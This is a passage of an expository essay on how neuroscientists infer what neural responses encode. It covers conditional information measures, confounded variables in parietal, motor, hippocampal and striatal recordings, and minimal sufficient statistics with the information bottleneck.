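| Conditional sensitivity to colour | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.31 | undefined |
| Invariance to colour | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1 |

The last row shows that invariance can mislead. A response that depends only on colour has an invariance to colour of 0.95 at 99 per cent agreement, and perfect invariance at 100 per cent. The score rises because colour varies less and less among apples of the same ripeness. An invariance score therefore means little unless the researchers also report how much n varied at each value of s.

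Conditional information can mislead in a different way when a response depends on a combination of variables. Suppose colour and ripeness are independent, and a response is high only for apples whose colour and ripeness don't match. The response alone carries 0 bits about ripeness, because half of the ripe apples and half of the unripe ones produce a high response. But an observer who also knows the colour can always work out the ripeness, so the conditional information is 1 bit and the conditional sensitivity is 1. The invariance to colour is 0. Reporting only the conditional sensitivity would make the response look like a perfect code for ripeness, even though nobody could read ripeness from it without knowing the colour.

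### Fisher information with a second unknown

Fisher information allows a similar analysis for continuous variables, but the result depends on whether the observer knows the nuisance variable. The earlier neuron fires 25 spikes, with slopes of 3 spikes per unit of one colour coordinate (s) and 4 per unit of another (n). Its Fisher information for a change in s alone is 0.36, which is J_ss, the entry for s in the Fisher information matrix. J_ss corresponds to conditional mutual information because both assume that the observer knows n.

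An observer who doesn't know n faces a harder task. If the neuron fires 28 spikes instead of 25, s may have risen by one unit or n by three quarters of a unit. The information that remains about s when n is also unknown is

J_ss − J_sn J_nn⁻¹ J_ns

where J_nn is the information about n alone, and J_sn and J_ns measure how far the effects of s and n on the response overlap. The subtraction removes whatever part of the response to s a change in n could imitate. By the Cramér-Rao bound, the reciprocal of the result is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of s can have when n is unknown.

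For independent Poisson neurons, J_sn is the product of the two slopes divided by the rate, summed over neurons. For this neuron, J_sn is 12/25 = 0.48 and J_nn is 16/25 = 0.64. The adjusted information is 0.36 − 0.48²/0.64 = 0, because one firing rate can't separate two unknowns.

If we add a second neuron that also fires 25 spikes, with a slope of 4 for s and 3 for n, the pair has J_ss = 1, J_nn = 1 and J_sn = 0.96. The adjusted information is 1 − 0.96² = 0.08, less than a tenth of the information available to an observer who knows n. The standard deviation of the best unbiased estimate of s is at least 3.6 units, compared with 1 if n is known. If the second neuron instead had a slope of 3 for s and −4 for n, the two overlaps would cancel and the pair would keep all of its 0.72 about s. The pair keeps most of its information about s only if its neurons respond to s and n in different enough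 proportions.

These formulas don't contain the correlation between s and n in the stimulus set, but Fisher information is still subject to the apple problem because the researchers have to estimate the slopes from data. If s and n always rise together, the data determine only their combined effect of 7 spikes per unit, so the slopes could be 3 and 4, or 7 and 0.

### When nothing is left to hold fixed

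Two variables are *coextensive* if each fixes the value of the other in every case considered. At 100 per cent agreement, colour and ripeness are coextensive in the experiment. There are no red unripe apples to compare with red ripe ones, and more trials won't produce any. Pohl and colleagues suggest using a species of apple that can be green when ripe. This would separate the two variables, because they are coextensive only in the original set of apples. Some other pairs can't be separated by any new stimuli. A triangle drawn on a flat sheet has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, so no drawing could show which of the two a neuron responds to.

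If n determines s, the conditional test is uninformative, even if s does not determine n. Once n is known, s has no uncertainty left, so I(s;r|n) is zero whatever the neurons do. For example, the exact shade of an apple determines whether it counts as red, so even an ideal detector of redness carries 0 bits about redness given the shade.

Something similar happens when n doesn't fix s but the brain can learn about s only through n. Suppose a participant wants ripe apples and can judge them only by colour. The best the participant's brain can do is treat red apples as ripe, and the response that guides the choice will carry no information about ripeness once colour is held fixed. The conditional test therefore classifies it as a response to colour. Someone who thought the response meant *ripe* would instead count responses to red unripe apples as mistakes, like taking a distant fox for a dog.

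Ripeness affects a purely visual response only through the retinal image, so if the whole image is held fixed, the response can't carry information about ripeness. To avoid this, researchers hold one or two cues fixed and let others, such as texture and shape, vary. Pohl and colleagues describe invariance as often resulting from inferring hidden properties from directly observable ones. On that view, a response to ripeness should persist when any single cue changes, but not when all of them do. Deciding which cues to hold fixed therefore requires some idea of what the brain is inferring.

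### Nuisance variables that nobody listed or measured well

The list of nuisance variables is never complete. Pohl and colleagues name an apple's age, its colour and the colour of its packaging, and a critic could add size, gloss or position on the table. Conditional measures account only for recorded variables. A value of zero for ripeness given colour is good evidence against a ripeness code, provided that colour isn't the only cue to ripeness. A positive value is weaker evidence for a ripeness code, because an unrecorded variable such as gloss might explain it.

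Recording a variable badly can be worse than leaving it out. Suppose that researchers studying the apples whose colour and ripeness agree 99 per cent of the time record the wrong colour for a random 5 per cent of them, but always record ripeness correctly. The response now matches the recorded colour on 86 per cent of trials and the ripeness on 89.2 per cent. The conditional test also wrongly points to ripeness, because the response carries 0.10 bits about ripeness given the recorded colour, but only 0.005 bits about the recorded colour given ripeness. Researchers who controlled for colour would therefore be more confident in a ripeness code that doesn't exist. The risk is greatest when one variable is easy to measure, such as the angle of a grating, and the other is hard to measure, such as an animal's attention.

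A decoder can miss more of the information about one variable than about another, and it can also overstate invariance. Invariance falls as the information about n rises, so an analysis that misses some of that information makes the response look more invariant than it is. Correlation can miss all of that information. For example, if a response is strong for very green and very red apples and weak for those in between, its linear correlation with redness may be zero even though it depends heavily on colour.

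Pohl and colleagues therefore urge caution about inferring invariance from finding no difference. Their example is the fusiform face area, a human brain region that responds more to faces than to other objects. Early brain-imaging work found that it responded to faces seen from the front and the side, which suggests invariance to viewing angle. But an average over the whole region could hide differences between groups of neurons.

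*Adaptation* offers another test, because many neurons and brain regions respond less when the same stimulus is repeated and recover when something they are sensitive to changes. If the response to a series of ripe red apples declines and stays low when a ripe green one appears, it does not distinguish the two colours. Pohl and colleagues report that in the lateral occipital complex, which responds to objects, changing an object's position or size disturbed adaptation less than changing the lighting or viewpoint. This shows partial invariance without decoding the properties, although the experimenter still has to choose which property to change.

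The amount of invariance also depends on how much of the response one considers. If one neuron is active for ripe apples and another for red ones, the pair has no invariance to colour, but the first neuron alone is perfectly invariant to it. Pohl and colleagues cite work on the primary visual cortex in which individual neurons were not invariant to contrast, although a decoder could recover orientation from the population regardless of contrast. Whether that population counts as invariant depends on whether r means all of its activity or only what a suitable readout would extract.

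### Changing the stimuli may change the code

The obvious solution is to use equal numbers of red ripe, red unripe, green ripe and green unripe apples. Information about ripeness then drops to zero, while information about colour stays at 0.53 bits (first column of the table). Researchers who study number take the same approach, varying the number, size and spacing of the items they display as independently as they can.

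But these measures, like mutual information, depend on the stimulus ensemble. Pohl and colleagues cite a study of auditory neurons that found higher specificity for naturally distributed sounds than for unnatural ones. A neuron may score high on the combinations an animal usually meets and low on a balanced set without either score being wrong.

The table also holds only if the response keeps following the same rule when the apples change, which it may not. A participant who discovers that half of the red apples are unripe may stop paying attention to colour. Attention to a task changes how sensitive responses are to motion or colour, and the brain may represent a property only when it has to. Even the well-known finding that the width of V1 tuning curves doesn't change with contrast may depend on the neurons having adapted to the contrast. A balanced experiment may therefore show accurately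 what a response tracks in the laboratory without showing what the same neurons tracked before the experiment.

Researchers can look for such a change by measuring the response to the same red ripe apple before and after they introduce the mismatched ones. If that response stays the same, the responses to the mismatched apples probably reflect the original code. If it changes, the code depends on the stimulus set, and the researchers still don't know whether it originally followed colour or ripeness.

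### Brette's objection

The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) that this kind of dependence undermines most talk of neural codes. The code for an experimental variable depends on details of the experiment that the coding variable, such as the number of spikes, doesn't carry. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes for a vertical grating at high contrast, and 10 if the grating is either tilted by 20 degrees or shown at low contrast. An experimenter who always uses high contrast can read 10 spikes as a tilt, but the rest of the brain can't tell from those spikes alone whether the grating was tilted or low in contrast.

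This objection is more serious for conditional measures, because they include whatever an observer who also knows n could learn from the response. For example, the response that is high only for mismatched apples gives a full bit about ripeness to someone who knows the colour and nothing to someone who doesn't. The objection is less of a problem for the adjusted Fisher information, which treats n as unknown.

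In one of the 27 commentaries on the article, Lehky and Sereno proposed studying large populations and the relations among their responses instead of single neurons. Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, replies that a population's response is no different in kind from a single neuron's, and that only the observer notices the relations between responses to different stimuli. This reply is reasonable if the complaint is that activity can't supply its own meaning, which is another of Brette's arguments, but it is much weaker on the point about missing details. In the Fisher example, adding a second neuron was enough to begin separating two variables that were confounded in one neuron's response, and a population can carry the contrast along with the orientation.

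Some details are harder to recover from the population. The tuning of V1 neurons depends on the animal's task, and Brette discusses a proposal for how the brain copes with this, in which higher areas instruct V1 to perform a particular calculation and can therefore interpret the result. Brette asks what happens if several higher areas send conflicting instructions, and what coordinates those areas if not their influence on one another. It is fair to ask for a mechanism, but these questions don't show that the brain lacks information about the task, and the behaviour of a trained animal suggests that the information is available somewhere.

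Schultz and Gava defended a broad definition of a neural code as the set of rules that neurons obey. They also said it wouldn't be reasonable to conclude that heart cells encode running speed because they fire faster when an animal runs. Brette objects that their definition gives no reason to exclude that conclusion. Conditional measures can provide a reason, because an animal can run slowly uphill or quickly downhill, so speed and effort can vary separately. If effort drives the heart, speed should add little information about the cells' firing once effort is fixed. But this test requires someone to have thought of measuring effort, and it wouldn't work for an animal that only ran on level ground.

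In *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, Barack and Jaegle (2019) say they disagree with Brette about both causality and representation, but limit their reply to causality. They defend dividing the brain into parts with separate functions, much as biologists assign functions to the heart and the kidneys, and argue that simple one-way relations between pairs of parts are compatible with a system full of loops. They accept that the contents of messages "still need to be determined". They therefore leave the argument about missing experimental details unanswered.

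Replying to this group, Brette warns about holding other things fixed. Suppose an office has twelve employees and a car park with ten spaces. Anyone who arrives earlier while the others keep to their usual times will find a space, so both observation and experiment support the claim that arriving early causes people to find one. But if everybody arrives earlier, two people will still be without a space. Brette concludes that relations between pairs of components, measured with all else equal, can be true and still misrepresent how the system works. This is a good point about explaining behaviour, but it has less force against the claim that a response tracks colour and not ripeness, because that claim is itself about a pair of variables. It does mean that showing what a response tracks does not show what the response does, and Pohl and colleagues treat use within the brain as a separate matter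 for the same reason.

*From mental representations to neural codes* (2019), a commentary by Gauthier and colleagues, proposes constraining hypotheses about representation with several kinds of data together, including behaviour and neural activity. Brette replies that behaviour can show only that an animal acts *as if* it had calculated something. This objection applies well to another commentator, Gallistel, who inferred from animals' navigation that their brains must subtract one angle from another. It is less fair to Gauthier and colleagues, because their constraints also include neural data.

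Brette does, however, give an example of neural data that seemed to confirm an expectation. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds largely by the difference in loudness between the two ears. For decades, researchers believed that the main neurons of the lateral superior olive, in the brainstem, encoded this difference in their firing rates. The recorded cells did follow it, but they also responded to differences in timing, overall loudness and the mixture of frequencies. In 2018, new recordings revealed that earlier experimenters had mistakenly recorded from local interneurons. They had missed the main neurons, which send signals to other areas, because those neurons fire only briefly. A conditional analysis of the old recordings might have revealed the other influences on the cells, but it couldn't have shown that they were the wrong cells. Better recordings did show this, which suggests that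 research on neural codes can correct this kind of mistake.

In *Modest and immodest neural codes*, Cao and Rathkopf (2019) think that some version of Brette's arguments works against the "immodest" codes that neuroscientists attribute to the signals they study, but not against "modest" codes that neurons might learn. They add that modest codes would probably explain only a modest amount. A neuron that receives the apple response might learn that high activity usually comes before a sweet taste, without any experimenter's list of colours. But if every red apple the animal had eaten was ripe, and every green one unripe, this learning would have given the neuron no basis for distinguishing colour from ripeness.

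## Four disputed variables in the brain

Neuroscientists have had long disputes about real recordings that resemble the imaginary apple example. Four of these disputes are about whether neural activity reflects the number of objects or their size, the direction of a reach or the muscles that produce it, elapsed time or distance run, and the value of an action or a slow drift unrelated to the task. In each case, the recordings at first fit both explanations.

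### Number or size in the parietal cortex

Some neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, change their firing with the number of dots on a screen. Adding dots also changes other properties of the image. Dots of a fixed size cover more of the screen as their number rises, and they are more densely packed if they stay within the same field. Experimenters can hold some of these properties constant, but not all at once. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses* compares five sets of dot patterns that researchers commonly use. In the set with a constant total dot area, the dots shrink as their number rises, and the correlation between the area of a dot and the logarithm of the number is −0.89. Keeping the dots the same size removes that correlation, but the total area then rises in proportion to the number.

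One remedy is to mix several kinds of dot pattern. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* describes parietal neurons in monkeys that viewed such mixtures. In seven neurons that preferred small numbers, the number of dots changed the firing rate by about 12 spikes per second. Total area, dot size and density had no significant effect, though the estimate for density was too imprecise to rule one out.

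Castaldi, Piazza and colleagues (2019), in *Attentional amplification of neural codes for number independent of other quantities*, separated more of the variables, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) in 20 people. fMRI detects changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. The patterns had 6, 10 or 17 dots, three average dot sizes and two field sizes, in all 18 combinations. Six of the largest dots cover 0.72 square degrees of the visual field and 17 of the smallest cover 0.68, so a brain region whose response depended only on total dot area would respond almost identically to both.

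Castaldi and colleagues found that a classifier could recover the number of dots at above-chance accuracy in every brain region they tested. When participants judged number, accuracy rose from 62 per cent in V1 to 67 per cent in the parietal cortex. When participants judged dot size, it fell from 61 per cent in V1 to 58 or 59 per cent in the parietal cortex. The researchers acknowledge that these accuracies could partly reflect other properties. Even in their design, patterns with more dots had a larger total area and a higher density on average.

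They therefore measured how much the activity differed between each pair of patterns, and used regression to test how well number, dot size, field area, total dot area and density explained these differences. Number explained some of the differences in activity that the other four properties didn't, and attention to number strengthened this effect, especially in later regions.

Number is exactly density multiplied by field area, so a conditional test that held both of those fixed would be uninformative. The regression can still distinguish number from density and field area because it compares pairs of dot patterns. For example, ten dots in a small field and ten in a large field differ in density and field area but not in number. A region that encoded density and field area separately would represent the two patterns differently, while a region that encoded number would represent them similarly.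 But no stimulus could separate number from the *product* of density and field area, since they are the same quantity.

Other evidence suggests that the parietal response isn't purely numerical. Pohl and colleagues cite an fMRI study that estimated which number each part of the parietal cortex preferred and found that this preference depended on item size. A conference abstract, *Numerosity is topographically mapped in the human parietal cortex* (2013), describes a parietal map of preferred numbers as robust to changes in simple visual features. Both could be true if changing item size shifts the preferred numbers across the map without changing their order.

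Pohl and colleagues suggest that the population may carry a mixture of quantities, from which later areas can extract number when a task requires it. The classifier decoded number from parietal activity less accurately when participants judged dot size, which fits this suggestion, although it could still recover number to some extent.

Variables left out of the regression might also explain the responses. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* discusses the view that apparent responses to number reflect contrast energy at high spatial frequencies, which is roughly the amount of fine detail in the image. This might explain why even V1 seemed to carry number, but the paper concludes that the growing evidence favours number itself. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* also reports maps for the number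 of sounds, though they are about a tenth of the size of the visual ones. Dot size and visual density can't explain the auditory maps, because sounds have neither, but a series with more sounds may differ in other ways, such as its total duration.

### Direction or muscles in the motor cortex

The motor cortex sends commands to the spinal cord, which activates the muscles. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from neurons in the motor cortex while monkeys reached in different directions. Each neuron fired most for one preferred direction, and its firing rate varied with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the reach. A reach 60 degrees from the preferred direction raised the rate above baseline half as much as a reach in the preferred direction.

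The *population vector* is the sum of arrows, one for each neuron, that point in the neurons' preferred directions and have lengths proportional to their firing. It points roughly along the reach, which suggests that the motor cortex encodes the direction of the hand's movement. But other studies found that the same area's activity correlated with force, speed, position, acceleration and many other variables, all of which are related by the laws of physics.

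In 2000, Emanuel Todorov proposed that the neurons simply activate muscles and that the direction signal is a by-product. The force of a muscle depends on its length and on how fast it is shortening, as well as on how strongly the nerves activate it. A muscle pulls less strongly when it is short or shortening quickly, so the brain has to send a stronger command to compensate. In Todorov's model, the population vector is therefore proportional to

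external force + m × acceleration + b × velocity + k × position

Position is the hand's displacement from the centre of the workspace. The constants are approximate values for a human arm: an inertia m of 1 kilogram, a damping b of 10 newton-seconds per metre and a stiffness k of 50 newtons per metre.

In a 15-centimetre reach from the centre, with a peak speed of 0.42 metres per second and a peak acceleration of 1.85 metres per second squared, the velocity term peaks at 4.2 newtons and the position term rises to 7.5 newtons by the end, while the acceleration term never exceeds 1.85 newtons. The two larger terms point towards the target throughout, so the population vector points roughly along the reach even though the model contains no separate signal for direction.

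Todorov also simulated 290 neurons that followed this rule and analysed them with a method from an earlier study of real neurons. The method tests how well target direction, position, velocity and acceleration each predict a neuron's firing, and labels the neuron with the best predictor. It labelled 43 per cent of the simulated neurons as direction neurons, close to the 47 per cent it had found among real ones. The correct figure for the simulation was zero. Even with exact firing rates instead of noisy spikes, the method labelled 19 per cent as direction neurons. Such errors can occur because a weighted sum of position, velocity and acceleration can resemble direction more closely than it resembles any one of its parts.

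Georgopoulos and James Ashe, who had carried out the original analysis, replied that their result didn't depend on the square-root transformation Todorov had criticised. Without it, they still classified 43 per cent of the real neurons as direction neurons. Todorov answered that this showed only that the bias was about the same with or without the transformation. Nobody can calculate the size of the bias from real recordings, because the correct percentages are unknown.

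A second exchange concerned curved movements. When monkeys drew spirals, the hand lagged behind the population vector by about 100 milliseconds on tight curves but only about 30 on wide ones. Some researchers took this to mean that the motor cortex controls tight curves more directly. Todorov's model produces a similar pattern with a constant delay. On a tight curve, the inward acceleration turns the population vector ahead of the direction of travel, while on a wide curve the outward position term holds it back.

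Daniel Moran and Andrew Schwartz objected that the model's muscles act as springs even when inactive, so a relaxed arm would float at chest height. Todorov repeated the analysis with a far more detailed muscle model and obtained a similar result. Stephen Scott fairly concluded that such models offer an alternative explanation but do not disprove that the motor cortex represents the movement of the hand.

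The candidate variables predict different signals when the hand moves a load. A pure velocity signal always points along the movement, while a signal for force and acceleration reverses whenever the hand slows down. In Todorov's model, the population vector reverses only if the movement is fast enough or the load heavy enough. When monkeys moved a pendulum, the population vector did reverse, and it reversed more often as the pendulum's mass increased.

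Another way to separate the candidates is to change the arm's posture, so that the same hand movement requires different muscles. In reaching experiments, neurons' tuning changed with posture in ways that fit a code for joints or muscles. During wrist movements, some neurons behaved like muscles, while others kept their preferred direction in space. But most of the latter changed their overall firing rate with posture, and Todorov showed that such changes could be enough to control the muscles correctly.

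Researchers still have to infer much of what the brain sends to the muscles. To estimate these signals, Hummert, Zhang and Schöner (2024), in *Inverting a model of neuromuscular control to estimate descending activation patterns*, worked backwards from joint movement through a model of the limb, its muscles and the stretch reflex. They consider it an open question how the brain keeps reaches smooth at different speeds.

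### Time or distance in the hippocampus

Some hippocampal neurons, known as time cells, fire at a particular moment during a delay. Researchers often record them while a rat runs on a treadmill, which keeps the animal in one place. At a constant speed, the distance the rat runs is proportional to the time elapsed. If the treadmill always moves at 40 centimetres per second, a neuron that fires after 10 seconds also fires after 400 centimetres.

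In 2013, Kraus and colleagues separated time from distance by varying running speed. *Flexible coding of time or distance in hippocampal cells*, a reanalysis of their data, describes six rats that completed 31 to 57 runs per session, each at a random speed between 35 and 49 centimetres per second. At these speeds, a neuron that always fires after 10 seconds would fire anywhere from 350 to 490 centimetres into the run, while one that always fires after 400 centimetres would fire anywhere from 8.2 to 11.4 seconds into it.

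This method is much less effective early in a run. A neuron that fires after 80 centimetres fires 1.6 to 2.3 seconds into the run, and a difference of 0.7 seconds is easy to miss if each burst of firing lasts a second or more.

According to a review, *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, most of the neurons depended on both time and distance to varying degrees, while some depended entirely on one or the other. This result has more than one interpretation, because distance is speed multiplied by time. At a fixed time, knowing the distance is the same as knowing the speed. A neuron that fired after a set time, but more strongly when the rat ran faster, would therefore also carry information about distance.

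Which variable the neurons encode may also depend on what is useful to the rat. In some sessions every run lasted the same time, so elapsed time predicted when the run would end and the rat would receive water. In other sessions every run covered the same distance, so distance was the predictor. Three of the rats took part in both types of session. The reanalysis examined whether the type of session affected the neurons, and its title describes their coding as flexible.

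Stopping the treadmill removes distance as a variable. *Time cell sequences during delay intervals are not dependent on brain state* reports that 9 to 12 per cent of neurons fired for a limited part of the delay, with little difference between running and not running. The neurons that fired this way with the treadmill off can't have been tracking the distance run. Most of these neurons, with or without running, peaked in the first five seconds, when time and distance are hardest to separate by varying the speed.

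In the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, the evidence favours elapsed time over distance. *Medial entorhinal cortex plays a specialized role in learning* describes recordings from 1,194 active neurons in mice that were free to run during a timing task. About 41 per cent of the neurons fired at a regular moment in each trial.

In the hippocampus, the same kind of activity may encode either time or distance. Heldman, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Time or distance encoding by hippocampal neurons via heterogeneous ramping rates*, trained mice on virtual-reality tasks that required tracking one or the other. They identified two groups of neurons that encode these quantities through gradual changes in firing. In one group, all the neurons quickly increase their firing when the mouse sets off, and then their firing declines at different rates. The growing differences between their firing rates indicate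 how far the trial has progressed.

### Value or drift in the striatum

The striatum, deep in the brain, is involved in learning which actions bring rewards. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which brings a reward with some probability. The probabilities stay the same for a block of trials and then change. Researchers estimate the *action value* of each option, meaning the reward that the animal expects from it, by assuming that the animal updates the value whenever it chooses that option:

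new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

If the learning rate α is 0.1, a reward of 1 raises a value of 0.5 to 0.55. Researchers then classify a neuron as an action-value neuron if its spike count correlates significantly with the value of exactly one action. Studies of this kind found that 12 to 40 per cent of striatal neurons correlated with an action value, depending on the significance threshold.

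In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing drifted randomly and independently of the task. The standard test classified 42 per cent of them as action-value neurons, although chance should have produced slightly less than 10 per cent. It classified the same share of simulated neurons that did follow an action value.

They then paired real recordings with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The test identified 36 per cent of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex as action-value neurons, along with 23 per cent from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43 per cent from the rat basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum.

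These false positives arise because action values change slowly as an animal learns, and many neurons' firing rates also change slowly. Two slowly changing series often rise and fall together by chance. The standard test treats every trial as independent evidence, so if both series happen to be high for 50 trials, it counts 50 coincidences when the true number is closer to one. Longer recordings don't solve the problem, and they make it worse for neurons whose firing rates follow a random walk.

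Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing a neuron's correlation with action values from its own session to its correlation with action values from other sessions. A neuron that follows action values should match its own session best. Among 214 basal ganglia neurons, each tested in three phases of the task, the standard test found action-value signals in 32 per cent of cases and the new test in 3.6 per cent. The new test misses more genuine action-value neurons, but in the simulation it still found 29 per cent of them, compared with 42 per cent for the standard test.

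They also identified a problem unrelated to drift. An animal could learn without calculating any action values, by directly adjusting its probability of choosing each action, known as its *policy*. When they simulated neurons that followed only such a policy, the standard test classified 38 per cent of them as action-value neurons. The policy correlates with both action values, in opposite directions, but noise often hides one of the correlations, which the test then treats as absent.

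Their solution uses the sum and the difference of the two action values. An action-value neuron, which follows one of the values, should correlate with both the sum and the difference, while a policy neuron should correlate only with the difference if the two values vary equally. They also varied the reward probabilities randomly from trial to trial to remove the effect of drift. In simulations, this test classified 32 per cent of the action-value neurons and 5 per cent of the policy neurons as action-value neurons.

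In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied by reanalyzing their earlier recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus of rats. They applied four stricter tests, including the comparison between sessions. Three of the tests detected more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The comparison between sessions detected fewer, but the number still exceeded chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

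Shin and colleagues argue that comparing sessions is too strict for their data. The better option switched sides at the start of every block and the blocks were of similar length, so action values from different sessions were correlated. The activity of a genuine action-value neuron would therefore also correlate with action values from many other sessions. This is a good reason not to treat the comparison as definitive, but it can explain the fall from 32 to 3.6 per cent only if the sessions were similar enough.

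They also looked at recordings from monkeys in which the values varied randomly between trials, so slow drift couldn't have created the correlations. In both species, individual neurons followed different mixtures of action value, the sum and the difference. Depending on the area, 26 to 63 per cent of the rats' action-value neurons also followed the sum, and 13 to 43 per cent also followed the difference. At most 23 per cent followed an action value but neither the sum nor the difference.

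These percentages don't show which pair of variables is the correct description. The sum and difference can be calculated from the two action values and vice versa, so the two pairs carry the same information. Shin and colleagues note that regressions on either pair fit equally well, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had made a similar point. A neuron might follow any weighted sum of the two values, and researchers have to decide, somewhat arbitrarily, which weights count as representing an action value.

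More recently, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* described recordings of 5,109 units in the mouse striatum and reported that stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to create action-value signals in some of those units. This is evidence about what causes the signals, but it doesn't by itself show whether they encode action values or policy.

### Winners, mixtures and artefacts

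One variable explained neural activity clearly better than its rival in only a few places, most clearly in the entorhinal cortex, where time explained it better than distance. More often, populations encoded a mixture of variables, as in the hippocampus and probably the parietal cortex. Drift may account for most of the apparent action-value neurons in the recordings that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reanalysed, but it doesn't account for all of those in other studies.

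Information measures alone could have shown whether a response depended on one candidate variable or a mixture, but only in experiments that varied the candidates separately. At a constant treadmill speed, a response carries the same number of bits about time as about distance, whatever drives it. Once the speed varies, conditional measures can show that a response depends on more than time, but not whether the second variable should be called distance or speed.

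Drift can bias estimates of information. The true mutual information between an action value and an unrelated neuron is zero, but an estimate that treats the trials as independent can be above zero. Testing a decoder on separate trials doesn't help if those trials are mixed in with the training trials, because neighbouring trials share the same drift. To detect this error, researchers need a comparison that preserves the slow changes but breaks any real connection between the neuron and the task.

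The motor cortex is the hardest case for these measures. In Todorov's model, the muscle command equals a particular weighted sum of force, acceleration, velocity and position, so the two descriptions must score the same. If researchers recorded muscle activation and found that the hand's movement added no further information about the neurons' firing, this would seem to favour muscle coding, but a defender of movement coding could reply that the neurons encode that weighted sum. The argument for calling it a muscle command is that Todorov could take the weights from measurements of the arm's mechanics, whereas a descriptive account has to fit them to the neurons' activity.

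## Recovering the variable from the responses alone

The direct method measures how much information spikes carry without specifying a property of the stimulus, but it can't show which property the neuron encodes. A more ambitious approach is to infer the property from the responses. If two stimuli have exactly the same effect on a population, no one could use its activity to distinguish them, so a description of what the population encodes shouldn't distinguish them either.

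### Grouping stimuli by their responses

Put two stimuli, s and s′, in the same group if they produce every possible response with the same probability:

p(r|s) = p(r|s′) for every r

Let g(s) be the group that contains s. A description of s is *sufficient* for r if it keeps all the information that s carries about r. A sufficient description is *minimal* if it can be computed from any other sufficient description, which makes it the coarsest description that loses none of that information. The grouping g is a minimal sufficient statistic.

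All the stimuli in a group have the same response distribution, so the response can't help an observer guess which of them appeared. The information about whatever g leaves out, I(s;r|g(s)), is therefore zero, and g is sufficient.

Suppose that some other description f also loses nothing. Then I(s;r|f(s)) is zero, so any stimuli that share a value of f must have the same response distribution. Since g groups together all stimuli with the same response distribution, f(s) determines g(s). Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, gives a general version that also covers continuous variables.

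Grouping stimuli that have the same response distribution sometimes recovers the variable when sensitivity and specificity disagree. They disagreed for the response that always depended on the half of the range and sometimes also on the quarter. In that example, orientations 1 and 2 have the same response distribution but 1 and 3 don't, so the grouping returns the four quarters, which keep all 1.5 bits of information. It also drops irrelevant details such as the day of the week.

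The procedure also works for the apples, within limits. If the response depends only on colour, ripe and unripe red apples fall into the same group. But if colour and ripeness always match, we can't tell from the procedure which of the two to name the groups after.

### Odd groups and tiny groups

The stimuli in some groups have nothing in common except the response they evoke. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate the unit showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle feature that all three shared. If a cat face and a car front activate the unit equally, they fall into the same group, and the recovered variable has a value that we could only call "cat face or car front". This variable accurately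 describes what an observer could learn from the unit, but it also means that the unit's response to a car can never count as an error in detecting cats.

Including more units in r would probably separate the cats from the cars, but it also makes the groups too fine. A V1 neuron with a symmetrical tuning curve that peaks at 45 degrees has the same response distribution at 40 and 50 degrees, so its groups are pairs of orientations. Adding a neuron that peaks at 60 degrees splits the pairs, so each orientation becomes its own group. If contrast also affects the firing rates, the groups shrink further, to combinations of orientation and contrast. In an artificial network, almost any change to a picture alters some activation slightly, so nearly every picture forms its own group. The coarsest description that loses no information is then about as detailed as the picture.

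Exact equality is also impossible to confirm with real neurons. If a neuron with Poisson noise fires 20 spikes on average for one stimulus and 20.01 for another, the stimuli belong in different groups, but a researcher would need about 1.6 million trials with each stimulus for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) goes as far as to say that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for very special distributions. Armstrong's result shows that one exists whenever the probabilities are given, so what is rare is a minimal sufficient statistic much simpler than the original data. Researchers who want a simpler description usually accept some loss. The *information bottleneck* looks for a description t of the stimulus that minimises

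I(t;s) − β I(t;r)

The first term penalizes detail about the stimulus, and β sets the weight given to information about the response. In the example with the quarters, describing a stimulus by its half keeps 1 bit about the stimulus and 1 bit about the response, while describing it by its quarter keeps 2 bits about the stimulus and 1.5 bits about the response. The half is the best description if β is between 1 and 2, and the quarter is best if β is above 2.

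*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) presents this adjustable trade-off as an advantage over exact sufficiency, which it is for compressing data. But when researchers want to find out what neurons encode, they choose between the half and the quarter by choosing β, and that choice is harder to notice than the choice of a label. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) adds that, for continuous variables, minimising this quantity has no formal connection to finding minimal sufficient statistics.

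An advantage of the exact grouping over mutual information is that it doesn't depend on how often each stimulus appears. It does depend on which stimuli are used, since adding distant foxes to an experiment with dogs could put some of the foxes in a group that had contained only dogs. Adaptation can also change the groups.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as the response. Two sounds that produce the same number of spikes at different times belong in the same group if r is the spike count, but not if r includes the timing. As Armstrong points out, whether a summary is sufficient depends on the variable it has to predict.

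### The most informative direction

Exact grouping is impractical for natural scenes, which are so varied that an experimenter can repeat only a few of them. In *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, Sharpee, Rust and Bialek developed a method called *maximally informative dimensions* for such stimuli. It assumes that a neuron's chance of firing depends on only a few weighted sums of the stimulus, and searches for the weights.

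Suppose the stimuli are 30-by-30-pixel patches of photographs. Each patch is a list of 900 brightness values, or a point in a 900-dimensional space. The researcher starts with a candidate direction v, which assigns a weight to each pixel. Multiplying each of a patch's brightness values by its pixel's weight and adding the products gives one number x for that patch.

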